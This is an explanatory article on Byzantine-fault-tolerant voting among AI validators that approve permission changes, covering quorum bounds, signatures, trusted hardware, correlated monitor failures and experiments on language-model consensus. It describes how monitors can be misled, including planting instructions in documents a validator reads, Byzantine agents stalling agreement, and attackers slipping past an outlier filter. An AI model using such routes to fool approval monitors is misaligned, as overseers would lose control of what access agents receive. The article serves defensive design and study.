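Both problems disappear if the validators judge each proposal once, before the three rounds begin, and the leader attaches the five signed approvals to the request. The rounds then decide only which approved change becomes number 42. Validator 5 can take part in them despite its objection, because it is then checking only signatures.

### Why seven validators need five approvals

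The numbers follow from two requirements. Take any two quorums of *q* validators each. They have 2*q* places between them, but only *n* validators exist, so at least 2*q* − *n* validators belong to both. If every validator in the overlap could be Byzantine, they could all sign two conflicting changes. To prevent this, the overlap must contain at least one correct validator:

2*q* − *n* > *f*

The other requirement is that the group can still decide when the Byzantine validators never answer:

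*q* ≤ *n* − *f*

Replacing *q* in the first condition with its largest allowed value gives 2(*n* − *f*) − *n* > *f*, which simplifies to *n* > 3*f*. The smallest group that tolerates *f* Byzantine validators therefore has 3*f* + 1 members. With seven validators and two faults, *q* must be more than 4.5 under the first condition and at most 5 under the second, so the threshold must be 5.

| Approvals needed out of seven | Smallest overlap of two quorums | Byzantine validators that cannot cause a conflict | Silent validators that cannot block a decision |
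|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 7 | 6 | 0 |

A group that cares much more about preventing conflicting decisions than about avoiding delays could reasonably choose six, but any two validators could then block every change.

Castro and Liskov explain the same bound without quorums. The group must be able to proceed after hearing from *n* − *f* validators, since the other *f* may be faulty and never reply. But the missing validators may be correct and just slow, in which case *f* of those that did reply may be lying. The *n* − 2*f* honest replies must outnumber the *f* false ones. With six validators and two faults, the group would have to proceed after four replies, and two of those could be false.

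Adding an eighth validator does not increase fault tolerance, because withstanding three faults requires ten validators. The operator must also raise the threshold from five to six, because two groups of five out of eight may share only two validators, both of them possibly Byzantine.

The threshold also determines how far the two Byzantine validators can sway a vote on which the correct ones disagree. A change that the five correct validators favour by three to two passes if both Byzantine validators approve it, and one they favour by four to one fails if both stay silent. Any three validators can block every change by abstaining, whether they are malicious, offline or unconvinced.

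### What the protocol promises

Agreement means that no two correct validators accept different changes for the same number. It holds no matter how long messages take, provided that at most two validators are Byzantine and nobody can forge signatures or find two requests with the same hash. The number of dishonest agents sending requests makes no difference. Castro and Liskov (1999) give the formal argument for their protocol in *A Correctness Proof for a Practical Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant Replication Algorithm*.

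Liveness is a weaker guarantee: every valid request eventually gets a decision, provided that message delays do not keep growing faster than the timeouts. During a long network attack, the validators may not reach a decision, but they will not reach conflicting ones. For a vote on a structural change, a request must have five approvals to count as valid, since no protocol can force validators to approve a proposal.

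PBFT does not keep requests confidential, because each validator sees them in full and a faulty one can leak them. It also does not stop an authorised party from making a harmful request. Castro and Liskov give the example of a user who writes garbage into a shared file, and their remedy is access control, which limits who may write to it. That remedy is not available in the deployment agent's case, because the validators are voting on access control itself.

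### When more than two validators are faulty

If a third validator fails, the result depends on how it fails. If all three go silent, the ecosystem halts because only four validators can vote. Nobody gains a new permission during a halt, but the group also cannot vote to remove one, so the operator needs another way to cut off the deployment agent if it starts damaging the production system.

Three Byzantine validators can split the group. Suppose they are validators 0, 1 and 2. They approve the thirty-day version with validators 3 and 4, and the permanent version with validators 5 and 6, so both versions have five valid signatures. If two gates each receive a different certificate, neither can tell from its own certificate that anything is wrong. Five Byzantine validators can fill a certificate by themselves, without deceiving anyone.

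Signatures can at least identify dishonest participants after such a split. Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2020) proved in *BFT Protocol Forensics* how many an investigator can name. If validators sign every PBFT message and at most four of seven are Byzantine, the investigator can always name at least three. This guarantee does not hold with five or more Byzantine validators.

When both decisions happened under the same leader, the investigator only has to compare the two certificates and list everyone who signed both. When they happened under different leaders, the culprits may have committed to the first change and later sent the new leader view-change messages that left it out, without ever signing two conflicting votes in one view. Those messages contradict their earlier commits, and the records of one correct validator are enough to show the contradiction.

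This evidence depends on details that don't affect the vote itself. In HotStuff, a later protocol, one extra field in each vote determines whether an investigator can name three culprits or only one in a seven-validator group. Sheng and colleagues also avoid threshold signatures, which merge many signatures into one, and instead use a combined signature that still lists who signed. A gate that keeps certificates for audits should use the same kind of signature.

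Even good evidence identifies only keys, and it exists only after a split, not when the validators all approve one harmful change.

### A secure connection is not a signature

Castro and Liskov's fast version of PBFT would leave no such evidence of most votes. It uses signatures only for replacing a leader, and message authentication codes (MACs) for everything else. A MAC is a short code that two parties compute with a secret key they share. On 1999 hardware, a signature took 43 milliseconds and a MAC about 10 microseconds. Castro and Liskov's *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (2002) describes a version that needs no signatures on protocol messages.

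The recipient of a vote can use its MAC to check who sent it, but cannot use the MAC to prove this to anyone else. If validator 3 shows an auditor a vote with a valid MAC from validator 2, the auditor cannot rule out that validator 3 wrote the vote itself, because both validators have the same key. Sheng and colleagues proved that after a split in the MAC version, no one can prove that any particular validator cheated, even with the complete records of every honest participant.

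Both methods create an authenticated channel, in which the recipient knows who sent a message. Only signatures are transferable, meaning that a third party can check them later, so a certificate that anyone can check must contain signatures. The execution gate could instead share a secret key with each validator and count their votes directly, but it could not then prove to an auditor that it counted honestly.

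Papers use the word "authenticated" in different senses. In *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer use it for systems with unforgeable signatures, although recipients know who sent each message even in their systems without signatures. Castro and Liskov use it for MACs. *The Honest Quorum Problem* assumes "authenticated channels" between AI validators and elsewhere defines authentication in terms of a signing identity. An engineer who read only the phrase "authenticated channels" might encrypt the connections between agents and wrongly conclude that this made the votes provable.

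### How the network changes the bound

The figure of 3*f* + 1 depends on what the designers assume about message delays and about the validators' hardware.

| Network | Additional means | Smallest group that tolerates *f* Byzantine validators | For *f* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous: no limit on delays | Signatures | No deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision | None |
| Partially synchronous: delays settle eventually | With or without signatures | 3*f* + 1 | 7 |
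| Partially synchronous | Trusted counters in hardware | 2*f* + 1 | 5 |
| Synchronous: a known limit on delays | No signatures | 3*f* + 1 | 7 |
| Synchronous | Signatures, with outsiders who check the result later | 2*f* + 1 | 5 |
| Synchronous | Signatures, with everyone online throughout | *f* + 1 | 3 |

The first row comes from *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985), which proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision in an asynchronous network if even one participant may crash. This holds even if no participant lies and every message eventually arrives, because a participant without a clock cannot tell whether another has crashed or is just slow.

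Their proof has two steps. The first uses a row of starting positions, from all validators favouring rejection to all favouring approval, in which each position differs from the next by one validator's preference. Somewhere along the row, the outcome must change between two neighbouring positions. If the validator that differs between them crashes immediately, the others cannot tell which position they are in, so at least one of the two positions could lead to either outcome.

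Fischer and colleagues then show that from any undecided state, some order of delivering messages leads to another undecided state. This can repeat forever, so the voters may never decide even though every message is delivered. Agreement is still possible in practice, and they suggest more realistic assumptions about timing, or protocols that finish with probability one. PBFT uses timing assumptions, which it needs for liveness but not for agreement.

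Dwork and colleagues gave two precise definitions of that timing assumption, called partial synchrony. In one, delays have an unknown limit. In the other, the limit is known but holds only after some unknown moment. A protocol cannot tell whether that moment has arrived, so it must stay safe before then and reach a decision afterwards.

They also proved that signatures do not lower the 3*f* + 1 bound under partial synchrony. To see why, suppose six validators, two of which may be Byzantine, must choose between versions X and Y of a change. The validators are divided into pairs P, Q and R.

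1. All six prefer X, but R is silent. P and Q cannot wait forever, so they eventually choose X.
2. All six prefer Y, but P is silent. Q and R eventually choose Y.
3. P prefers X, R prefers Y, and Q is Byzantine. Messages between P and R are very slow. Q treats P exactly as in the first case and R exactly as in the second.

In the third case, P sees what it saw in the first, so it chooses X, and R chooses Y for the same reason. Q signs its conflicting statements with its own keys, so it forges nothing. P and R could expose Q by comparing the messages it sent them, but their messages to each other arrive after both have decided.

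When the network is synchronous, P and R can wait long enough to compare before they decide. Danny Dolev and Raymond Strong used this in 1983 to tolerate any number of Byzantine participants, as the blog Decentralized Thoughts (2019) explains. The leader signs a value and sends it to the others, and each recipient adds its signature and passes it on. In round *k*, participants accept a value only if it has *k* different signatures, starting with the leader's. After *f* + 1 rounds, anyone who has accepted exactly one value chooses it, and everyone else chooses a default such as "no change".

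Requiring more signatures in each round prevents a dishonest leader from revealing a value to only one honest participant in the final round, too late for that participant to warn the others. With two Byzantine participants, a value that arrives in the third and last round needs three signatures, so at least one comes from an honest participant who has already passed the value on to everyone.

An execution gate that was offline during the vote cannot use the rule in this way. It may later receive three valid signatures, but they don't prove that they arrived on time. Decentralized Thoughts notes that the protocol therefore fails for passive or offline clients once half the participants are Byzantine. Smaller synchronous groups also leave less evidence. Sheng and colleagues proved that when a group of 2*f* + 1 splits, an investigator can identify at most one culprit.

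Relying on a known time limit is risky in a vote among AI agents, because a validator may need seconds for one request and many minutes for another that requires it to read logs. Castro and Liskov warn that an attacker can delay a correct server until the others exclude it as faulty, which is usually easier than breaking into it. Partial synchrony is the safer assumption for the seven-validator example, although it requires the extra validators.

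### What trusted hardware changes

The larger group is necessary because of equivocation, so hardware that prevents equivocation allows a smaller group. *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance using Trusted Execution Environment* (2021) gives an example with three participants, A, B and C, and a majority rule. A, a dishonest leader, proposes and supports one version to B and a different one to C. B and C each count two votes out of three and accept different versions.

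Each participant can have a small trusted component that numbers every message it signs and never uses the same number twice. If A signs the first version as message 1 and the second as message 2, C receives message 2 and notices that message 1 is missing. C refuses to continue until it has seen both, and then it has proof that A lied. In other designs, the component calculates a label from the view, the change number and the round, and will not sign two statements with the same label. *Vivisecting the Dissection* (Bessani, Correia and colleagues, 2023) describes the first approach as detecting equivocation and the second as preventing it.

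With such hardware, five validators can tolerate two Byzantine ones, and a quorum needs only three. Two quorums may have only a Byzantine validator in common, but the hardware prevents it from voting for two conflicting changes. Bessani and colleagues consider the smaller group the main benefit of trusted components. Validators need different software and administrators to fail independently, and both are in limited supply.

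For structural changes, however, the smaller quorum makes a wrong approval more likely. If two validators are Byzantine, five approvals out of seven include at least three from correct validators, but three approvals out of five may include only one. The two Byzantine validators and one correct validator that misjudges the request could then give the deployment agent its access. Ordinary servers do not have this problem because every correct copy applies the same fixed check. A group of AI validators could use trusted counters to settle the order of changes, but it should still set a higher threshold for approving them.

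*Scalable Byzantine Consensus via Hardware-assisted Secret Sharing* (2016) describes an attack on this hardware in which the host restarts a component from an old saved state, so that it uses one number for two messages. To prevent this, the component compares its saved state with a permanent counter built into the chip and stops if they do not match. The attacker can then cause an outage but not a split. Updating such a counter took 80 to 250 milliseconds on Intel's hardware, a delay that matters for a busy database but not for an occasional vote.

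Researchers still disagree about these smaller groups. Gupta and colleagues argued in 2023 that attackers can leave a requester waiting for replies even after the group has decided, because the requester needs matching replies from *f* + 1 participants and only one correct participant may have finished. Bessani and colleagues responded with a paper that accepts the problem is real but shows that some larger groups have it too. One of their remedies is a single reply that carries signed proof of the decision, much like the certificate that the execution gate requires.

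### Mixtures of faults

Treating every faulty validator as Byzantine is cautious, since many just crash. Basilic, a family of protocols, separates three kinds of fault. Byzantine validators may do anything, deceitful ones mainly threaten agreement, and benign ones mainly threaten liveness. *The Honest Quorum Problem* reports its condition for consensus, which, with *t* Byzantine, *d* deceitful and *b* benign validators, is

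*n* > 3*t* + *d* + 2*b*

Seven validators could thus tolerate one fault of each kind, since 3 + 1 + 2 = 6, or three benign faults if there are no other faults. Either is more than the two faults that PBFT allows. The example does not gain this tolerance as it stands, because three crashed validators still stop every vote under its fixed rule of five approvals. A group that wants to tolerate three faults in this way needs a protocol designed for it.

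Basilic also has a weaker condition, *n* > 2*t* + *d* + *b*, for systems whose participants may disagree temporarily and reconcile later. Some blockchains can accept temporary disagreement, but it suits permissions badly because an agent with write access for ten minutes can delete a database before the validators reconcile.

### Who is faulty, and when

All these bounds limit the number of faulty validators, but an attacker may choose which validators to corrupt before the vote (a static adversary) or during it, after watching the messages (an adaptive adversary). The threshold results in *The Honest Quorum Problem* assume a static adversary. That seems optimistic for AI agents, since an attacker who learns which validator is undecided can plant instructions in the documents that validator is about to read.

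In a deterministic protocol such as PBFT, an attacker who chooses which validators to corrupt during the run cannot break agreement as long as the total number corrupted stays within *f*. The proof already covers this case, because an attacker who takes over validator 3 halfway through could have controlled it from the start and made it behave well until then. Adaptive attacks matter more when a protocol picks leaders or small committees at random, because the attacker can wait to see who is picked and then corrupt them. The synchronous protocol in *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds, Expected O(n^2) Communication* takes ten rounds on average against a static adversary and sixteen against a strong adaptive one.

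An attacker can also exceed the limit gradually, by compromising one validator in January, another in March and a third in June. Castro and Liskov's 2002 system therefore restores every replica at regular intervals, even if no one suspects a fault. The limit of *f* then applies only to faults within a short window, which can be a few minutes. An operator of AI validators could similarly replace their keys and reload their software and memory from clean copies, provided that those copies do not contain the flaw the attacker used.

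Restoring validators does not help if they all fail at once. Castro and Liskov warn that when failures are strongly correlated, exceeding the limit of *f* faulty replicas is almost as likely as a single fault, so replication brings little benefit. They advise operators to give each replica a different administrator, a different operating system and, if possible, independently written software.

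## Why a correctly run vote can approve a harmful change

Byzantine agreement ensures that correct validators accept the same change, but they may all accept a bad one. A separate requirement, validity, limits what a correct validator may accept. Ordinary servers can meet it by applying a fixed test. AI validators deciding whether a deployment agent should have write access have to use judgment, and several may judge wrongly at once.

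### From fixed tests to judgment

Many protocols require external validity. As *Quick Order Fairness* (2021) defines it, a correct validator accepts a proposal only if it passes a test that the designers chose, that every validator knows, and that a computer can evaluate quickly. On a blockchain, the test might be that every transaction in a new block has a valid signature and that nobody spends the same coin twice (*Byzantine Agreement with Less Communication*, 2021).

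If validators apply a fixed test and at most two of the seven are Byzantine, three approvals are enough to show that a change passed, because at least one came from a correct validator that ran the test. Castro and Liskov point out that, similarly, dishonest users of a replicated service cannot break a rule that every operation preserves, however many of them there are. For example, a ledger will never contain an overdraft if its transfer operation rejects them.

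*The Honest Quorum Problem*, published by Jun He and Deying Yu in July 2026, describes what happens without such a test. They also develop OpenKedge, a related system for controlling agents' changes, so they have an interest in the problem, but readers can check the proofs. In the paper's opening example, which closely resembles the deployment agent's request, an operator proposes to upgrade a deployment account from read-only to write access in production. The validators all receive the same request and evidence, and they sign correctly and on time. They approve the upgrade even though it breaks a rule that keeps two parts of the system apart.

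He and Yu call each wrong judgment of this kind an epistemic fault. The validator is still "honest" in the sense of the paper's title, because it has followed the voting protocol. A Byzantine fault-tolerant protocol does not detect the mistake, because the validator sends the same messages as a correct one.

Validators can sign the same hash while disagreeing about what the request permits. Suppose a request is for access to "my-bucket/\*", where the asterisk stands for any file name. One validator's software may interpret this as including every subfolder, and another's may not. Because both validators signed the same hash, the gate counts their signatures together, although they approved different amounts of access.

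### Why a stricter count does not help

*The Honest Quorum Problem* proves that neither requiring more signatures nor giving more weight to the best validators is enough to stop a correctly run vote from approving a harmful change. The proof compares two situations that the gate cannot distinguish.

Suppose five validators approve the deployment agent's request. The access is harmless if the production system has no connection to the customer database, but it exposes customer records if an engineer connected them last week. The evidence given to the validators does not show whether the two are connected, so they sign the same approvals in both cases, and the gate receives the same identities, hashes and signatures. Any rule that uses only this information must therefore accept both changes or reject both, even when the vote is unanimous.

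The proof allows validators to make any mistake, though real validators are usually right. Anyone who relies on that accuracy is adding an assumption about how often validators are wrong together. The paper lists this assumption as one of four possible foundations for trusting a certificate, along with a deterministic test, a trusted verifier, and independent evidence that rules out the harmful situation. Under the theorem, designers can choose any of these, but they must choose at least one and defend it.

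### Setting a threshold for mistaken validators

Suppose a designer assumes a limit on mistakes. Let *e* be the largest number of protocol-following validators that wrongly approve the same harmful change. Let *u* be the largest number that fail to approve a good change because they reject it, abstain or run out of time. Neither number includes the *f* Byzantine validators. The threshold *q* must then meet three conditions.

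| Property | Condition | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | *q* > *f* + *e* | Byzantine validators can add their signatures to the mistaken ones |
| Agreement | 2*q* − *n* > *f* | Two quorums must share a validator that signs only one change |
| Liveness | *q* ≤ *n* − *f* − *u* | A good change must pass without the Byzantine and unusable votes |

The condition for agreement is unchanged and does not depend on *e*. A mistaken validator still signs only one change for each place in the history, so it cannot help create two conflicting certificates. Agreement would hold even if all seven validators were mistaken.

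Combining the conditions shows how large the group must be. Some threshold between the limits can exist only if

*n* > 2*f* + *e* + *u* and *n* > 3*f* + 2*u*

When *e* and *u* are zero, this reduces to the classical requirement *n* > 3*f*. The inequalities leave out rounding, so a designer should check the final whole-number threshold against the table.

When approval takes five of seven votes and two validators are Byzantine, the validity condition still holds if two of the other five mistakenly approve a harmful change. The liveness condition fails if even one of those five mistakenly refuses a good request, because the two Byzantine validators can stay silent and leave only four approvals. Seven validators are therefore enough for servers that all apply the same test, but not for AI validators that sometimes reject good proposals.

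*The Honest Quorum Problem* attaches a probability to *e* because nobody can be certain that it is a true maximum. For a chosen risk δ, *e* is the smallest number for which the probability that more than *e* validators wrongly approve is at most δ. The limit *u* has its own risk, ε. If δ and ε are both 5%, the two limits hold together at least 90% of the time. The guarantee of agreement does not depend on these probabilities, provided that at most *f* validators are Byzantine.

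The 5% figure can apply to a whole workload or to a single proposal. The paper's definition for a whole workload requires a 95% probability that no harmful proposal in it gets more than *e* wrong approvals. Its worked example estimates how often a single proposal exceeds that limit, which is a much weaker guarantee. If each harmful proposal independently has a 5% chance of exceeding the limit, someone who submits twenty has a 64% chance that at least one will.

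### Seven clones and a mixed committee

The worked example by He and Yu has seven validators and 1,000 imaginary requests to change cloud permissions, half of them harmful. They invented the inputs to show how the calculation works, and no language model judged the requests. The example compares two committees. One consists of seven copies of one model with the same prompt, and the other draws on three model families with varied prompts and information sources. The example assumes one Byzantine validator, except in the last row of the table below, which assumes two.

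| Committee | *f* | *e* | *u* | Validity needs | Agreement needs | Liveness allows | Workable threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven clones | 1 | 5 | 2 | At least 7 | At least 5 | At most 4 | None |
| Mixed | 1 | 2 | 1 | At least 4 | At least 5 | At most 5 | 5 |
| Mixed | 2 | 2 | 1 | At least 5 | At least 5 | At most 4 | None |

No approval threshold works for the clones. Five of them may wrongly approve the same change, and the Byzantine validator can add a sixth approval, so only a unanimous vote would be safe. But a good change can count on only four approvals, well short of unanimity.

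The mixed committee works only with a threshold of five. It stops working if it has to tolerate two Byzantine validators, as in the deployment agent's case. Nine validators with a threshold of six would be enough, as long as the two added validators did not raise *e* or *u*.

A more cautious designer could treat every mistaken validator as Byzantine and apply the classical formula to *f* + *e* faults. With one Byzantine and two mistaken validators, this requires ten validators, whereas the separate conditions require seven because mistaken validators do not equivocate.

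He and Yu assume that mixing models lowers *e* from five to two. The calculation shows how much such a reduction would help, but not whether mixing models achieves it.

### When one cause misleads several validators

The number *e* depends less on how often each validator errs than on how often they err together. Suppose each of seven validators wrongly approves 10% of harmful changes. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that at least five approve the same harmful change is

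21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 + 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.00018

or about 0.018%. That is roughly one harmful change in 5,700. If the validators always make the same mistakes, five or more approve 10% of harmful changes, over 500 times as many.

Even an occasional shared mistake can greatly increase the risk of approving a harmful change. Suppose each of seven validators wrongly approves 10% of harmful changes. A common blind spot makes all seven approve the same 1%, and their errors on the rest are independent. The group then approves about 1.01% of harmful changes, nearly all because of the blind spot. Adding more copies of the same validator cannot bring this below 1%. *The Honest Quorum Problem* proves more generally that if one cause makes enough validators approve a harmful change, the risk of a harmful certificate is at least the probability of that cause.

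This group can approve harmful changes even though the correlation between any two validators' mistakes is only about 0.09. Another group could have the same correlation and the same 10% error rate but never approve a harmful change. For example, three validators might err on 12.7% of harmful changes, one on another 31.8%, and none on the rest, with the validators who err chosen at random each time. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges were worth about two independent votes. Such a measurement is evidence of shared mistakes, but it does not establish how often a whole quorum fails.

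The proofs of classical theory require only that at most *f* validators are faulty, whatever causes the faults. Independence matters because it gives the operator a reason to believe that this limit will hold. Writers disagree about whether the theory assumes independent failures. He and Yu write in their work on Semantic Quorum Assurance that it does, but they write in a later paper that Byzantine validators may collude.

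Fixed tests can also fail together. In February 2025, three widely used programs on Holesky, an Ethereum test network, accepted an invalid block because their settings contained a wrong contract address, according to Sigma Prime's *The Pectra Holesky Incident*. *Majority Fork Protection Through Distributed Validator Technology*, a forum post that argues for a particular remedy, reports that most validators then voted for the invalid chain and that recovery took about three weeks. The programs came from different teams, but this did not prevent the failure because all three had the wrong setting.

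### Counting sources of error

Validators that rely on the same evidence can all make the same mistake, just as validators that share a setting can. He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, suggest counting the fewest separate faults that could affect enough validators to pass a change. If five of the seven validators read the same monitoring feed, the count is one, because a single false reading could lead all five to sign, which is enough for a full certificate.

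Adding validators while keeping the threshold at five cannot raise the number of separate faults needed to approve a harmful change, since the original five validators can still pass it. To raise that number, the operator has to give some validators different evidence or raise the threshold. If no source of error affects more than two validators, misleading five takes at least three separate faults.

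In He and Yu's simulation, three reviewers voted by majority after one source became corrupted. When all three used that source, they approved 97.3% of harmful changes if they had the same model and 96.8% if they had different models. Reviewers with the same model but separate sources approved 6.7%. These results follow from failure rates that He and Yu chose, so they are not evidence about real language models. The comparison also leaves out faults shared by a whole model family, so it cannot show that varied evidence matters more than varied models.

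Counting mistaken validators also does not show which ones tend to fail together. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, classes He and Yu's threshold scheme as a form of vote counting and proposes instead listing the groups of validators that may fail together. A change passes only if no single group contains all its approvers. In tests on payment approvals, a rule that required approvers to have read at least two separate sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments. The best vote-counting rule was equally safe but blocked 7.4%.

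For the deployment agent, this would mean refusing a certificate whose five signers all relied on the same deployment log. The rule depends on an accurate list of groups, but an operator can often find out who read which log. That is much easier than finding out how often five validators will make the same mistake.

### Can an operator measure the risk?

To estimate *e*, an operator gives the validators many proposals whose correct answers are already known and counts how many validators wrongly approve each harmful one. Harmful proposals should rarely get too many approvals, so measuring how often this happens takes many tests. If none of 500 harmful test proposals gets too many approvals, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 0.6%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million harmful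 test proposals without a failure.

Those proposals need reliable answers, and the easiest source is a program that can test whether each change is valid. But if such a program exists, the operator can run it on real proposals and has less need for the vote. Where no program can decide, experts or audits have to supply the answers, and they are slower and sometimes wrong. The measurements are therefore likely to be best for changes that a program can check, where the group needs them least. Past incidents can also supply answers, since people often learn afterward whether a change was harmful, but a well-run system will have few incidents.

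The estimate also goes out of date, because a new model version, prompt, search index or tool can change which mistakes the validators share. *The Honest Quorum Problem* recommends that an estimate typically expire after 30 days, and immediately after any such change. A company that hosts a model online may update it without notice, so the paper also suggests regularly asking the model test questions to detect changes in behaviour. Repeating three million tests with seven validators every month would require 21 million judgments each time, which few operators are likely to pay for.

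When an estimate expires, the paper suggests sending requests to a human reviewer or falling back to a conservative threshold, such as *n* − *f*. In the seven-validator example with two Byzantine validators, *n* − *f* is five, which is already the threshold in use, so only the human reviewer would add protection.

The estimate is least reliable against an attacker. Tests on ordinary requests measure the validators' average performance, but an attacker can look for an unusual request that misleads most of them. As Zanolini puts it, whoever chooses the proposal also chooses which monitors fail, within the set the attacker can reach. The operator would need a limit that holds for every proposal an attacker could write, and no sample of past requests can establish one.

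The operator can test the validators with deceptive proposals, which may reveal that *e* is too low but cannot prove that it is high enough. Accepting only a narrow kind of request, such as temporary access to one of ten named systems, also helps because it leaves fewer ways to mislead the validators. The thresholds are still useful for identifying a design's assumptions. But for write access to a production system, a measured value of *e* is weak evidence of safety when anyone hostile can submit proposals.

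### Using rules, tests and proofs

If a safety condition can be written as a precise rule, a program should check it and refuse any change that fails, regardless of the vote. In the original vote, one validator's objection could not stop the deployment agent from getting access to customer records. If the ecosystem's policy forbids such access, a program can compare the requested permission with a list of protected databases and block the request, however many validators mistakenly approve it.

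The execution gate can run the rule, or each validator can run it before signing. Running it in both places protects against a fault in either. *Quick Order Fairness* notes that protocols for partially synchronous networks can easily add such a test if every participant checks each proposal.

The 120 test tasks that He and Yu prepared show what these rules look like. For example, emergency access requires an approved ticket and may last at most four hours. An operator may delete a copy of a database only if nobody is querying it and it is less than five seconds behind the original.

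A rule can have flaws that are easy to miss, so every validator could run it correctly and still approve a dangerous change. He and Yu's rule for firewall changes accepts any range of source addresses whose text starts with "10.", since addresses of that form belong to private networks. But the range "10.0.0.0/0" also starts that way, and the "/0" means that it includes every address. On systems that accept this notation, the rule would allow a change that opens the firewall to the entire internet.

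A rule also needs accurate data. In one task, a monitoring service reports that a database copy is idle while three queries are running on it, so a rule relying on that service would allow the deletion. The copy may also be idle during the vote and busy an hour later. The gate should therefore check the condition again immediately before it acts, preferably with data from a different source than the one the proposer cited.

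Some dangers are easier to find by testing than by writing a rule. An operator can apply a proposed change to a copy of the system and check whether the deployment agent can now read a protected file. Such a test can reveal unexpected effects, but it covers only the actions somebody thought to try.

A mathematical proof can cover every possible action within a model of the system, but nobody can yet produce such a proof for a large language model. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a rule-based program, which engineers can prove correct against its specification, with a 13-billion-parameter model, which current proof systems cannot handle.

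*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) avoids this problem by assuming that the model may request anything and proving limits on what the surrounding code will let it do. According to the paper, this is likely to be worth the effort only for a few powerful abilities, such as making payments, changing the structure of a database or starting new programs. It would be reasonable to add write access to production.

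Checking a rule is fast once somebody has written it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of formal methods, reports monitors that take milliseconds per rule, but describes translating ordinary language into formal rules as an open problem. An instruction such as "grant only the access that the task requires" has no obvious formal version, because somebody must first decide what the task requires.

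A strict monitor also has to treat uncertain facts as true or false, even when a program is only 80% confident that a file contains personal data. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) proposes carrying the probability through the whole check instead. This keeps useful information, but the operator still has to decide how much risk to accept and whether to trust the 80% estimate.

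A sensible arrangement is to let rules veto changes and use AI validators for the remaining questions, such as whether the deployment agent needs the access. Some experimental evidence supports combining the two. Zanolini added to a group of language-model monitors a program that checked payment details against company records. The larger group could support an approval rule that withstood all the measured attacks, which the original group could not. Persuasive text has no effect on such a program, but a forged record can still make it give the wrong result.

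The rule should also come from a different source than the votes. If an operator asks the model that runs several validators to turn a written policy into code, one misreading of the policy could affect both the code and those validators' approvals.

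## How language models behave as voters

Researchers can measure how often different AI models make the same mistake. They have also tested whether language models can reach agreement when the models themselves decide what to propose, when to give way and when to stop.

### Agreeing on a number

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tests groups of agents on a simple task. Each agent starts with a random whole number between 0 and 50, and the group has to settle on one of the starting numbers. No agent has a reason to prefer one number to another. In each round, every agent sees what the others proposed and why, proposes a number, and votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two-thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds.

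In 600 runs without adversaries, the agents all agreed on one of their starting numbers only 41.6% of the time. An ordinary program would succeed every time after one exchange of messages, for example by choosing the lowest number. The agents ran on two small versions of Qwen3, an open-weight model family from Alibaba, and the larger version did much better.

| Condition, with no adversaries present | Runs that ended in valid consensus |
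|---|---|
| Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters | 15.8% |
| Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters | 67.4% |
| Larger model, prompt does not mention adversaries | 75.4% |
| Larger model, prompt warns that adversaries may be present | 59.1% |
| Groups of 4, both models | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% |

Agents that received the warning took about twice as long to agree, even though it was a false alarm in these runs. An operator who expects real attacks has little choice but to include such a warning.

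Most failures were timeouts, even when Berdoz and colleagues added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones. The attackers rarely got the group to stop on a bad result, but even one prevented agreement in most runs. They did this without equivocating, which was impossible because the simulator delivered each agent's message unchanged to everyone.

The task's wording may explain part of the damage. One line of the honest agents' instructions requires all agents to propose the same number, while another requires only the honest agents to do so. An agent that follows the first line literally will wait for an attacker to agree.

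*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) tests a similar game against the classical theory. The experiments used 15 honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller open model, and a growing number of attackers. With that many honest agents, the condition *n* > 3*f* allows up to seven Byzantine ones, but the agents often failed to agree with far fewer. In one set of ten trials with two attackers, they agreed once. With six attackers, they never agreed, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

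This does not refute the theory, under which a suitable algorithm exists but a group of prompted models need not behave like one.

Anand and Pappas then added a few lines of ordinary code to filter what each model receives. If there are two attackers, the code removes the two highest and two lowest numbers from each round's proposals, and the model receives only the rest. The model still chooses its own next number. With this filter, the groups agreed in about 100% of trials. The filter also worked when it was set for too many attackers, removing six numbers from each end when the group had four, two or no attackers.

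The filter kept working with more than seven attackers only because they had instructions to push the group towards very high or very low numbers, which the filter removes. An attacker that proposed values within the honest agents' range could get past it.

Removing extremes also requires proposals that can be put in order. Validators could use it to agree on how many days the deployment agent's access should last, but not to decide whether the agent should have access at all or which of two firewall rules is safer.

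### Do newer models do better?

The models in both experiments are far weaker than the best ones available in 2026, and stronger models reach consensus more readily. *AgentsNet* (2025) tested ten models on a consensus task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored a perfect 1.00, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout scored below 0.70. Scores varied more on a leader-election task, from 0.19 to 1.00.

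*Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) studied agents that sometimes choose the same goal and must settle who gets it. Five of the seven models tested agreed in the first round in more than 90% of these conflicts. Two Llama models did so in only 71% and 61%, and a random draw had to settle 9% and 16% of their conflicts. For every model, teams finished sooner when the models decided than when a fixed rule favoured the agent with the lowest number. Letting models decide can therefore be worthwhile, especially if code can break a deadlock.

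Copies of one model that face the same conflict have good reason to answer alike. That helps agents coordinate, but it is a weakness in validators that should catch one another's mistakes.

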